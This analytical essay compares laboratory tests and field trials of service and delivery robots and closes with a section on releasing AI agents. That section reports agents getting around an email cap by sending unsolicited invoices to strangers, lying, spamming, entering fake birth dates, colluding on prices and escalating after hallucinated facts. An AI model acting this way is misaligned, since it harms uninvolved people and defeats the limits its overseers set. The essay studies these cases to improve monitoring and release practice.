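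Earlier projects had tested robots with older people under tighter control. CompanionAble invited six people to spend two days in a prepared test home, where they could use the robot freely for up to six hours a day. ALIAS ran two-day trials with five people. SERROGA put a robot in real homes for up to three days but set tasks for each day. DOMEO's robots spent a total of 287 days with older people, but had no arms and rarely moved around.

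A script fixes the order of events, and many of Hobbit's faults depended on that order. Users could choose among 17 functions, and any function could follow or interrupt any other, which makes 272 ordered pairs. A script that goes through every function once covers 16 of them. It would also have the user teach the robot an object before asking for it, so nobody would discover that people forget to do this. Hobbit sometimes drove off to its charger while the user was still playing a game on its screen, which would never happen in a script that finishes one task before starting the next. Scripts make sense when a robot can do only a few things or when researchers want to compare users.

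Scripted failures can also make it too easy for people to help. In a separate laboratory experiment, Bajones had 19 pairs of people build Lego models while a Hobbit carried parts and instructions between them. A hidden operator made the robot fail during the second of three rounds. Each time, it announced what was wrong and what to do, for example that it was stuck and needed a push. People were usually willing to help, especially whoever had given the last command. The experiment shows that people will help when they know what the problem is, but users in the home trials often found that hard to work out. Some could not tell whether the robot had malfunctioned or they had made a mistake themselves.

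The confusion over the break button would probably have appeared if a few older people had spent several days in a test home with no instructions about what to do. Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues (2018) therefore go a little too far in *Hobbit* when they conclude that only trials in real homes can reveal how people misinterpret a robot during unscripted use. The project team ran two pilot trials in Vienna in 2014, one lasting two weeks, and used the faults they found to improve the robot, but they evidently did not find or fix every fault.

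### How use changed over three weeks

The entertainment functions were among the most popular. Of the 18 users, 16 said they had used them often or sometimes, and 12 said they worked well. Only one user said the robot was good at picking up objects. Vincze and Bajones report that more than half would still want an arm, even if it cost as much as the rest of a €3,000 robot. Users were more interested in a helper than in a companion to replace human contact. One told Bajones, "He's interesting and amusing, but I don't want to live with him forever."

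Households probably used the robot less as the trial went on, but the logs are weak evidence of this because the team lost more data towards the end. Only six of 16 households tapped the touchscreen more in the second half of the trial than in the first. The Swedish users, some of whom kept diaries, mostly used the robot to entertain visitors and otherwise went back to their own televisions and computers. Many users felt obliged to try the robot every day because they had agreed to take part, so daily use in a trial can overstate how much people would use a robot they had bought.

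Halfway through each trial, after about 11 days, Hobbit began as planned to address users by name, stay with them longer and offer to return the favor when they had helped it. At first it offered this after every interaction, which soon annoyed people. The team made the offers less frequent during the trials, and users then stopped noticing them. The offer might have seemed charming in a single laboratory session, because it became irritating only with repetition.

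None of the users said that Hobbit made them feel safer at home. On a questionnaire about emotions when dealing with robots, 10 of 16 respondents had a more negative attitude after the trial than before. Bajones attributes this to insecurity and anxiety. Fading novelty and the robot's repeated failures would both make people use it less, so their effects cannot be separated.

Newer studies have the same difficulty. *Co-STAR* (2026) tested a robot that led mental exercises for people with dementia in nine homes. The households completed 31 sessions in a week, and six reached the target of at least two. Technical faults limited use more often than lack of motivation. That is encouraging, but one week is too short for the novelty to wear off. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families with children generally used the robot less over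 time, but they kept using the main learning activities longer than the jokes and dances. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that few field studies follow the same people through repeated encounters, so an average can hide individuals who lose interest.

The Hobbit users also had unusually good support. The team spent two to four days setting up the robot and explaining it, users could phone a contact person at any hour, and engineers visited when the hardware broke. A company with thousands of customers would struggle to offer this, and without it more people might have given up. Only one of the 18 users left early, but with so few users the true dropout rate could be from well under 1 percent to about 27 percent, even before allowing for the support. The users were also volunteers, and Bajones cites research showing that older people tend to praise a prototype's developers and blame themselves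 when it is hard to use.

### Serving drinks in care homes

A care home has staff who can help with a robot, but the robot also affects many more people than it would in a private home. *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, by Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues, describes trials in a Danish and a German care home, and in a university canteen and concert hall. The robots offered drinks because many older residents do not drink enough.

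The researchers chose synthetic voices that sounded very natural to them, but residents had considerable trouble understanding the voices, and researchers often had to repeat every sentence. When the Danish robot guided a resident through the building, its loudspeakers faced forward, away from the resident walking behind it. Inviting a few older people to the laboratory would have exposed both problems. At the concert hall, the voice was loud enough until a crowd gathered.

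Serving a drink also turned out to require medical knowledge. In the Danish home, almost every resident had special drinks in special containers, and in the German one the robot had to avoid giving sugary juice to people with diabetes. A nurse could explain this before anyone built a robot, but it would be harder to predict who would be in the room. The German researchers had collected consent on the floors where they planned to work, but residents from other floors, relatives and other staff turned up too. Some of these bystanders lived in the home, so the researchers could not close the area off.

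In the German home, remote operators worked in plain view, and one participant asked how he was supposed to trust the robot if its operator did not. In the concert hall, the operators worked out of sight on a balcony, so visitors may have left with an exaggerated idea of what robots can do. The same may have happened in Seoul, where field operators hid from customers.

### When staff say no

Many residents of the German home agreed to take part, but the staff were more reluctant to give full consent. Langedijk and colleagues suspect that some did not know what to expect, because the researchers were based far away and had not involved everyone in the preparations. They recommend meeting staff in person and explaining that the robot will not replace them. Even with an explanation, staff may have had good reasons to refuse, such as not wanting cameras at work.

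*Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes refusals at two workplaces outside the care sector. At one, a university's student services center, the researchers wanted a talking robot to answer new students' questions. They had arranged a trial for January 2024, but new managers took over shortly before it and canceled it. The researchers won them over after months of meetings, videos and a complete list of the robot's possible dialogues. The robot started work just before the next academic year.

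Staff at a Scottish charity's drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers at first refused to host a robot, although one of the researchers had volunteered there for two years. They had never seen the robot and could not imagine how it would fit in. After a demonstration they agreed, but asked that it stand in the lounge, where visitors could choose whether to approach it. They also changed its job. A manager proposed that it enroll people in English courses, but staff did not want to open their database and the colleges did not cooperate, so the robot explained how to rent a bicycle instead.

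No test of the robot could have predicted these outcomes, because the objections did not depend on how well it worked. Showing it to the staff earlier might have prevented some of them. Staff can also improve a robot once they accept it. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a trial at several dementia-care sites, where caregivers' comments led the developers to change session length and how the robot recovered from problems. The caregivers also wanted to adjust its tone and prompts without programming it.

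Refusals also bias the evidence. A care home that turns a robot away produces no logs, interviews or satisfaction scores, which leaves researchers with much less to publish. Published trials therefore come mostly from places where managers and staff were willing to have a robot. Ashkenazi and colleagues did write about being refused, but both sites had relented by then.

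## Why laboratory tests missed these failures

The failures had five main causes. Sometimes developers had not modeled a physical condition, such as clear glass, snow or the light at a junction. Sometimes they had planned for users but overlooked other people nearby. Some people changed their behavior because a robot was there. Other problems arose only with many robots or after a long time. The rest came from institutions: the law, workplace staff or local politics.

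The table sorts the main cases by cause and estimates whether a feasible laboratory test could have exposed each problem. Outsiders seldom know whether the developers actually ran such a test. Some cases fit more than one cause. The Tallinn bus crash, for example, began with a misread signal but hurt passengers who had nothing to do with the robot.

| Cause | Case | Problem | Could a laboratory test have caught it? |
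|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodeled conditions | New York plaza | Small stones lifted a barrel's drive wheels | Yes, with gravel on the floor |
| | Tallinn in winter | Robots got stuck in snow | Yes, on a snowy parking lot |
| | Four-city pilots | Broken sidewalks and short walk signals stopped robots | Yes, with cracked paving and a timed crossing |
| | Chicago bus shelters | Robots drove through clear glass | Yes, with one clean pane |
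| | Tallinn bus crash | A robot crossed on red after dark | Partly, because the mix of lights was local |
| People who are not users | Peccioli | Cars backed up behind DustCart | Yes, on a mock street |
| | European airport | Robots disrupted queues and stopped in people's way | Yes, with a few colleagues as passengers |
| | Pittsburgh curb ramp | A robot blocked a wheelchair user's way off the road | Yes, by comparing the map with the ramps |
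| | Flagstaff campus | Near misses where paths crossed | Partly, because the worst crossings had to be found on site |
| | Tempe | A robot allegedly reversed into a parking attendant | Probably, with a dummy behind the robot |
| People who change their behavior | DustBot in South Korea | Young people abused the robots | Partly, because a test cannot show how often |
| | Tallinn in winter | Help from strangers hid how often robots got stuck | No |
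| | Hobbit in private homes | Users suspended patrols without realizing it | Yes, in a test home without a script |
| Fleet size and duration | Hobbit in private homes | Two false alarms a day | Partly, because most needed long ordinary use |
| | Chicago, August 2026 | Rerouted robots blocked a sidewalk | Partly, in a simulation of the group |
| | Chicago, Lincoln Park | A resident soured on the robots as more arrived | No |
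| Institutions | Peccioli | Traffic law had no category for the robot | No |
| | German care home | Staff were reluctant to consent | No |
| | Chicago lawsuits | Customers alleged that robots scanned their faces | No |
| | Chicago's 1st Ward | An alderman refused an expansion | No |

A laboratory test could have caught eight of these twenty problems, and probably also the reversing robot in Tempe. These proportions are weak evidence about laboratories in general, because every problem in the table surfaced in the field. If a company catches a fault in the laboratory and fixes it, the public never hears of it, so any list of field failures makes laboratory testing look worse than it is.

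Engineers could have caught most of the problems with physical conditions and bystanders in the laboratory, for example by buying a pane of glass or asking colleagues to stand in line. But a laboratory has no way to reproduce the problems that arise from working with a city council.

### Why developers overlook feasible tests

Clear glass, a known weakness of optical sensors, is the most obvious example of a failure that a better test would have found. But competent engineers can overlook such a test, partly because of how they choose tests.

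Ortega and colleagues studied the testing of the Kelo AD disinfection robot and report that its engineers mostly treated it as a black box, deriving tests from what it was supposed to do rather than from how it worked inside. This is standard practice and works well when the specification is complete. But a specification for a cleaning robot describes floors and is unlikely to mention that people wait outside toilets, and engineers who work this way don't test for requirements the specification leaves out.

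Risk analysis can have a similar gap. Kelo's engineers used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each component can fail and estimates how severe, how likely and how detectable each failure is. This is a good way to find a weak motor, but in the airport a robot could stop in front of a toilet door with every component working. The engineers also did a separate hazard analysis, which can include dangers that arise without a fault, but only if someone thinks of them.

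Engineers also have to decide what counts as passing a test. The airport robots would have done well on one that counted only collisions. Ortega and colleagues found that a single pass/fail criterion might not describe a test correctly when several components interact, and that more detailed criteria were hard to specify and took much effort to document.

Finally, the people in a test may not behave like bystanders. Kelo's written plan for the detection tests allowed the engineers to put the robot in front of "a poster or a real person". A poster may be enough to check whether a camera recognizes a human shape, but it won't step aside, hesitate or walk around the robot just as it starts moving again. Colleagues do move, but they know what the robot is meant to do and aren't in a hurry to get somewhere.

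People could have found some of these problems just by asking or looking, without a laboratory test or a field trial. Examples are the misplaced waiting point in Pittsburgh, the special diets in care homes and the legal risk under the Illinois privacy law. A company that divides its work into laboratory tests and field trials may skip this step, although it is cheaper than either.

### What only real bystanders and real fleets can show

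Developers are poor at predicting how strangers will treat a robot. Starship's developers worried that people would destroy their robots and were surprised when people helped them. Laboratory tests would have done little to correct their expectations, because participants have agreed to take part and know that someone is watching. A participant who pushes a stuck robot may be doing it to help the experimenter.

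Laboratory work becomes useful again once someone has seen the behavior outside the laboratory. The Japanese simulation of children abusing a robot and the laboratory work on Hobbit's confusion of touches with gestures both followed observations of this kind.

The number of robots matters because they can get in one another's way, and *n* robots form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Pittsburgh had at most three robots out at once, which made 3 pairs. Coco had fifty in Chicago in February 2026, which made 1,225. Most of those fifty never met, but robots that leave the same station or wait outside the same restaurants do. Simulation can cover much of this if it matches how popular the real restaurants are.

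Short laboratory tests can't show how people's reactions to a robot change over months. Engineers can run a robot continuously for a week to wear out its motors, as Kelo did in its endurance tests, but they can't speed up the change from finding a robot cute to finding it a nuisance, or the time it takes a household to get bored with one.

Institutions respond to more than a robot's performance. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) introduces a report by the standards body ASTM International and three other organizations. The report suggests that governance may hold public robots back more than technology does. Companies face rules that vary by city and responsibilities that are often unclear. The cases from Peccioli to Chicago give the report's conclusion some support, though it also suits an industry that would like simpler rules.

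Calling every refusal a failure is also questionable, because a trial that leads to an informed refusal has served its purpose. When the 1st Ward's alderman turned down an expansion, the companies lost business, but residents who disliked the robots got what they wanted.

### A safety standard and its gaps

Safety standards could make developers run tests that they would otherwise overlook. The main international standard for service robots is ISO 13482 (EN ISO 13482 in its European version). Kelo's engineers used the 2014 edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, in their hazard analysis. It covers non-medical personal care robots, such as mobile servants, robots that assist people physically and robots that carry people.

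Robotics researchers have criticized this edition for assuming private settings and neglecting crowds, social norms and misbehavior. The cases support all three criticisms. A robot that stops when someone comes close is usually safe in a living room, but in a moving crowd the person behind may fall over it, as a pedestrian in England almost did. A robot can keep its distance from every individual at a café and still cut through the queue. Tests with cooperative users also don't show how a group of bored teenagers will behave.

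ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision circulated for comment, extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones, so it covers many more of the machines that people meet in public. The main changes listed are a new structure, new clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and elevators, more detail on wearable robots, and the removal of robots that carry people.

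Neither those changes nor the draft's clause headings deal with crowds, social norms or misbehavior. Some of the broader headings could cover parts of the problem. "Awareness of robots by humans" is relevant to drivers who overlook a robot 51 centimeters high, and others deal with mental stress, autonomous decisions and unauthorized use. The revision may partly answer the critics, but its outline is still organized more around the machine and its hazards than around the places where it works.

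The draft's limits matter more for delivery robots. It sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so a manufacturer could follow it fully without learning how a robot should cross a street. The crash in Tallinn and Emily Ackerman's encounter in Pittsburgh both happened where robots cross streets. The draft also excludes cleaning robots that other standards cover, probably including large floor cleaners like those in the station and the airport. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so a robot that blocks a sidewalk without endangering anyone may fall outside it.

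According to a footnote, manufacturers who use certain data, such as the speeds at which people approach a machine, should consider whether the figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This wording leaves out bystanders. On a sidewalk, the intended user may be a student waiting for a food delivery, but the people at risk include everyone the robot passes on the way.

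Manufacturers may have to wait for the final text of ISO 13482. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on July 24, 2025, and its catalog page, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed the draft in the approval phase in June 2026. A webinar by the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", but this does not establish that ISO has published it. ISO has also begun work on requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its entry for an April 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, describes service robotics as suitable for people of "any age or ability", which is closer to conditions on a sidewalk.

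Example test methods in a standard could close some of the gaps quite easily, though they would not help with behavior that nobody has yet observed. The 2024 draft has annexes with such methods for braking distance and for robots that board elevators. Similar annexes could cover tests with a clean pane of glass, a person walking close behind the robot, or a wheelchair user who needs the ramp where the robot is waiting.

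### How a small company tested its robot

Kelo had 20 software developers, five of whom wrote most of the robot's software. They designed the tests in steps of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the robot stood still while it looked for a person, and in harder ones it turned on the spot or drove. The most complex tests covered a complete disinfection run, in which navigation, person detection and lamp control had to work together. The engineers also varied the difficulty of the rooms and routes. If a robot passes one step and fails the next, its developers have a fair idea of what caused the failure. But Kelo's team did not follow the order strictly, and was already testing navigation and person detection together in July and August 2020, early in the ten months.

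The engineers left some pass marks unset early on and concentrated on measuring the robot's performance, so that they could later base those marks on data. This is reasonable for the time it takes to disinfect a room, but risky for safety, because a team may be tempted to set the pass mark at what the robot already achieves.

The exploratory sessions revealed unusual cases that the risk analysis could have missed. The engineers then added relevant ones to the written plan for endurance tests so that they would be checked routinely. Over ten months they filed 16 reports of test incidents, mostly about hardware, while their ordinary test reports mostly recorded software failures. A list of public incidents leaves out failures like these.

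Kelo had built a tool to link each test to the relevant requirement, risk and fault, but the engineers used it only occasionally because entering the data took too long for such a small team. So when a company can't tell outsiders whether it tested a robot for a certain hazard, it may be hiding something or it may not know.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that even with more resources, engineers could not create unusual situations beyond what their test environment offers. They also find it hard to say how much testing is enough. The study covers one robot and draws on interviews with three developers, and Ortega and colleagues say that generalizing would require more cases. Kelo may well be more careful than most, since it let researchers examine its records.

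### A checklist built from mistakes

Liang and colleagues collected what had gone wrong when they took robots into public places. They had 42 years of such experience between them, in North America and Europe. Each listed the steps they had taken in their own deployments, or wished they had taken. The combined list grew too long to use, so they arranged it in a table and moved the details onto the backs of virtual cards.

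The resulting checklist arranges 48 topics in a grid. Its three rows cover the time before, during and after a deployment, and its three columns cover the robot, the humans in the study and the public site. Researchers can pick the topic cards they need on a website, add their own items and download the list. The team interviewed six outside experts for an hour each and revised the checklist in response. One expert would visit the site first and choose a robot to suit it, while another, like several team members, would let the robot influence the choice of site.

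According to the checklist, researchers should visit the site at the time of day when the robot will run, because a transit station at night gives a false idea of the same station by day. They should look for gutters and tactile paving, try the Wi-Fi in several spots, and keep emergency exits clear. They should test as much as possible in the laboratory, but further testing with the robot at the site is listed as indispensable. The checklist also includes staying in touch with janitors and security guards, who are often the first to know when something has changed.

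The checklist covers bystanders and institutions far better than a component-based risk analysis would. A team that followed it would have met the care home's staff early and noticed the small stones in a plaza. It is less useful for a commercial fleet because it is written for researchers who bring a robot to a site for a limited time.

The checklist's benefits are plausible but unproven. The experts found it compelling, and one said, "I would have needed this checklist 2 years ago!" But the finished version has been tested in only one deployment, run by one of the checklist's authors. It helped her anticipate questions from the building's administrators, who wanted much more detail than she was used to giving. It did not prevent a motor from overheating in an unexpectedly large crowd. A fair test would compare teams that use the checklist with teams that don't, which would be difficult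 because every site is different.

### Bystanders who never agreed

A participant in a laboratory study normally learns what will happen, signs a form and can leave at any time, but a bystander in a public trial has none of these protections. Liang and colleagues tell researchers to plan for consent before anyone meets the robot, put up signs about data protection, move the signs if people overlook them, and give the public a way to contact the team, for example to have their data removed.

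These measures mostly concern recordings, which a company can delete afterwards if somebody objects. They would not have helped the parking attendant in Tempe or the passengers on the Tallinn bus, because a fall can't be undone.

Public trials would be impossible if every passer-by had to give permission, and cyclists and builders who put up scaffolding don't need it either. People accept such risks because a public authority sets rules and someone is liable for the damage. By that standard, a council vote or a ward survey can stand in for individual consent, provided that the voters know what they are agreeing to. But a majority may still accept a risk that falls mainly on others, such as wheelchair users, who can't step off the curb to get around a robot as most people can.

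Researchers also have a reason to withhold some information from the public. If people know that a hidden operator is steering the trash barrel, they may not behave as they would toward an autonomous robot. An expert who reviewed the checklist added a reminder to prepare a "cover story" about eye tracking for the public. The expert may have meant only a simple explanation, but a story meant to hide the cameras' purpose would conflict with the checklist's advice to inform people.

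Bystanders have not agreed to take part in a trial, so a developer owes them at least the tests it could have run without them. The broken bus shelters are therefore harder to excuse than the change of heart in Lincoln Park. Robots can be tested with a pane of glass away from the public, but the companies could hardly have learned elsewhere what they learned in Lincoln Park.

### What field trials miss

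Field trials also have weaknesses, most obviously that they can miss rare events. The 3,000 trips in four American cities were too few to rule out an incident rate that would be alarming in a large service. Researchers can create a rare condition in a laboratory and repeat it, which makes laboratory tests much better for comparing two versions of a robot.

In the invented Chicago example, 1 obstacle in 1,000 is a clean pane of clear glass, and all three sensors miss a pane on 73 percent of approaches. If new software cut that rate to 10 percent, 20 approaches with each version on a test course would produce about 15 misses with the old software and 2 with the new, so the improvement would be easy to see.

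On the street, glass is so rare that the rate of missed panes would fall only from *p*₁ = 0.00073 to *p*₂ = 0.0001 per obstacle. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company would need about

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 16,000

obstacles with each version. By then, robots with the old software would have failed to see about a dozen panes.

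Conditions at a trial site also change between one version of a robot and the next. On a rainy day, the handlers of Liang and colleagues' robot noticed more people than usual in the university rotunda, waiting out the rain instead of passing through. They wrote this down partly because the checklist had prompted the team to record unusual behavior. If the team had installed new navigation software that morning, it might have blamed the software for trouble caused by the weather. Similar effects probably go unnoticed in many field trials.

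Ortega and colleagues recommend reusing data from field tests in automated tests, which would combine some of the strengths of both. Serve and Coco could replay their recordings from the bus shelters to every new version of their software before releasing it. This works well for glass because it doesn't move. With pedestrians, it works only until the new software acts differently from the old, because the people in the recording were reacting to what the old robot did.

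## What the robot trials imply for releasing and monitoring AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps with little human direction. It can send emails, spend money and change files, so it can affect people who never chose to deal with it, much as a delivery robot affects bystanders. Since 2025, a few companies have let agents run real businesses, and the results give some idea of which lessons from the robot trials apply to agents.

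### A shop in an office

The nearest counterpart to a town trial was a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, which tests AI safety, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

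The shop was less of a field trial than the one in Peccioli because its customers were Anthropic employees. But they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, whereas Peccioli's residents mostly wanted DustCart to succeed.

The agent lost money. It passed up a $100 offer for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, then started offering them again within days.

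On March 31, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning, it wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

### What a simulation had already shown

Andon Labs had tested models in a simulated shop before it helped set up the real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which the model wrongly assumed that its orders had arrived, so it could not stock the vending machine. It sent urgent emails about a critical failure and declared the business closed after about 18 simulated days. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent another email to protest.

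The simulation had already shown that an agent could lose track of the facts during a long task and then escalate, so the blazer incident was a new form of a known weakness. The simulation did not test how the agent handled haggling, because the simulated customers responded to prices but did not plead for discounts. A few colleagues could have exposed the agent's weakness to haggling in an afternoon, much as Anthropic's employees did.

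Simulations have since become more demanding. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several that cover online stores or a supermarket. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor to the original test that lasts a simulated year and draws on lessons from real deployments by adding adversarial suppliers and delays. The Japanese researchers used their observations of children in a shopping mall in the same way. Developers can then repeat in simulation a problem they first met in public.

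Simulated profits are a poor guide to real ones, however. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with an average balance of $11,182. None of the real businesses that agents started in trials later that year made a profit, probably partly because a simulated vending machine comes with customers, while a new business has to find them. The simulation did show competing models emailing one another to coordinate prices, which would be hard to see in a real market.

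### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic then switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools and opened shops in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, says that weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving things away, but this worked badly. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This was a common-cause failure, like that of the three sensors in Chicago that missed the same pane of glass.

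An employee asked the shopkeeper to agree to a contract for January's onions at a price fixed in advance, and neither agent objected. Another employee, who happened to know that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, stopped the deal. A test plan would be unlikely to include onion futures, but a general rule that a person must review unusual contracts would have caught the problem.

After several months, Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking the agent, so the company let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try. The reporters got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). They tested both the old and the new version, and this account does not separate the results. Still, successful attacks may decline only because the attackers are bored, just as complaints about a robot may decline because people have given up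 complaining.

### Agents among strangers

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that some customers learned of the experiment only as they entered. Luna started with $100,000 and had about $60,000 left in September.

That August, news that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts attracted attention. But Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Staff at Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. They then reviewed its recommendation and carried it out. As with the delivery robots in Seoul, people did more than the public could see. One of the shop's clerks told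 *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist.

A short trial can be misleading, as a café in Stockholm shows. Soon after it opened in mid-April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona, it attracted 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. By November, it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The novelty had probably worn off, but Andon Labs had also replaced the underlying model and the weather had turned cold.

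Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. That mistake wasted only the company's money, but others wasted outsiders' time. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. It also sent suppliers emails marked as emergencies to correct its own orders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers it unethical to take time from people who have not opted in, and wants a person to approve any action that affects them. The suppliers and police officers were bystanders, like a pedestrian who has to step around a robot.

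The company Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI agents $300 each, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as they could. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails in 72 hours and earned nothing from customers. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached its limit on outgoing emails, bought another email service, and was blocked there too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices itself. These and a second agent's invoices totaled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs canceled them all.

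Bottleneck Labs had reason to expect trouble, because the single agent in its earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, had lied and sent spam within 24 hours. The next trial had seven agents running for three times as long, for a total of 21 times as many agent-hours. The company learned a lot from it, but some of the harm fell on strangers.

The latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had tighter rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that they banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Three of the strongest available models each started five businesses. All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so the ranking favored an agent that did very little. A safety record can have the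 same flaw, because a robot that is never used has no collisions.

### Limits that an agent can't walk around

San Francisco's first robot permits limited the number of machines, their speed and the districts where they could drive. An AI agent can email anyone, wherever they are, so the equivalent limits are on which accounts it can use, whom it can contact, how much it can spend and how many copies run at once.

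These limits work best if they restrict an effect rather than the use of one tool. Bottleneck Labs' agents had a cap on emails and got around it by sending invoices. A cap on the number of strangers contacted by any means would have been harder to evade, especially if software outside the agents' control enforced it.

A developer can loosen the limits in stages, and it should decide beforehand how much exposure each stage needs. By the 3/*n* rule used for the four-city robot pilots, ruling out more than 1 serious harm in 10,000 tasks with 95 percent confidence takes

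*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

clean tasks. The following stages are invented, but they show how such a plan might look:

| Stage | Who can be affected | Main limits | Clean tasks before widening | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed pilot | The developer's staff | A person approves every payment and message | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Small pilot | Customers who agreed to take part | Approved contacts only, low spending cap | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
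| Limited service | Customers and some strangers | Daily caps on spending and on strangers contacted | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A release stage with no serious harms does not guarantee that the next will also have none. If the first stage had *n* tasks, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which would produce about 30 serious harms in a next stage of 10*n* tasks. The actual number would usually be much lower, but a developer that could not accept 30 should expand the release more slowly.

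Correlated failures make the requirement much stricter, as they did for robots that kept driving the same routes. If the 30,000 tasks are 3,000 situations repeated ten times each, and the agent always handles a given situation the same way, the developer would need 300,000 tasks to reach its original target. Copies of one agent that deal with similar customers are likely to fail together. The developer would also need 300,000 tasks if failures were independent but it heard of only one harm in ten.

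One serious harm should not automatically end a trial, but it raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000. The developer should set this rule in advance, because a company that can keep extending a trial will eventually get the figures it wants.

Task counts also leave out time. A hundred copies that each complete 100 tasks a day would reach 30,000 tasks in three days. That is enough to find a fault that occurs at random, but the Stockholm café's customers took months to lose interest. A stage should therefore also have a minimum duration. If the developer replaces the underlying model, as Andon Labs did at the café, most of the count should start again.

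### What to count

None of this helps if the developer leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. Bottleneck Labs' agents had no customers, so a record of harm to customers would have been empty, even though the agents harmed people by sending them spam and false invoices. A count of serious harms has to include these people, just as a count of robot injuries has to include passengers hurt when a bus brakes for a robot.

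The trial record also has to include human help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in technology company offices, with more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who was only pretending to want them, but a human reviewer stopped the email. Although nobody was harmed, the attempt should count against the agent, because a later stage may have no reviewer. Well-meaning customers also sometimes reminded an agent that it was supposed to make money, much as strangers pushed delivery robots out of the snow.

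A low number of requests for help is not always a good sign. In the December trial, GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did more by itself, including tasks the other models passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Rewarding agents for needing less help could lead them to make more false statements.

In 2024, NIST, the American standards agency, announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program that combines evidence from three kinds of test. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims, red-teaming has people try to make it fail, and field testing examines what happens when people use it normally. The pilot used mild tasks such as planning meals or discussing television series without spoilers. A system that reveals the end of a series may also reveal more sensitive information, so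 testers can look for this weakness without anyone getting hurt.

ARIA's field testing would probably have revealed how easily a friendly customer could talk the shop agent into a discount. It is less suited to finding harm to bystanders, because its testers have agreed to use the system. Such a test falls somewhere between a laboratory test and a public field trial, by the definitions used for robots.

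### How word of a problem gets out

Bottleneck Labs recorded every message and action of its agents, but it stopped the invoicing only after seeing complaints from recipients. One job seeker, who was getting about three emails a day from another agent, asked on the forum Hacker News whether anyone else was receiving them. Complaints were therefore useful even though the logs were complete, because nobody was reading the logs with the recipients in mind.

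A bystander can see a delivery robot and may find a phone number on it, but the recipient of an invoice may not know that an AI sent it, let alone who runs the agent. Agents could include the operator's name and an independent address for complaints in every message to a stranger. Chicago's complaint line for robots shows that a channel the companies do not run is valuable and should open before the trial starts.

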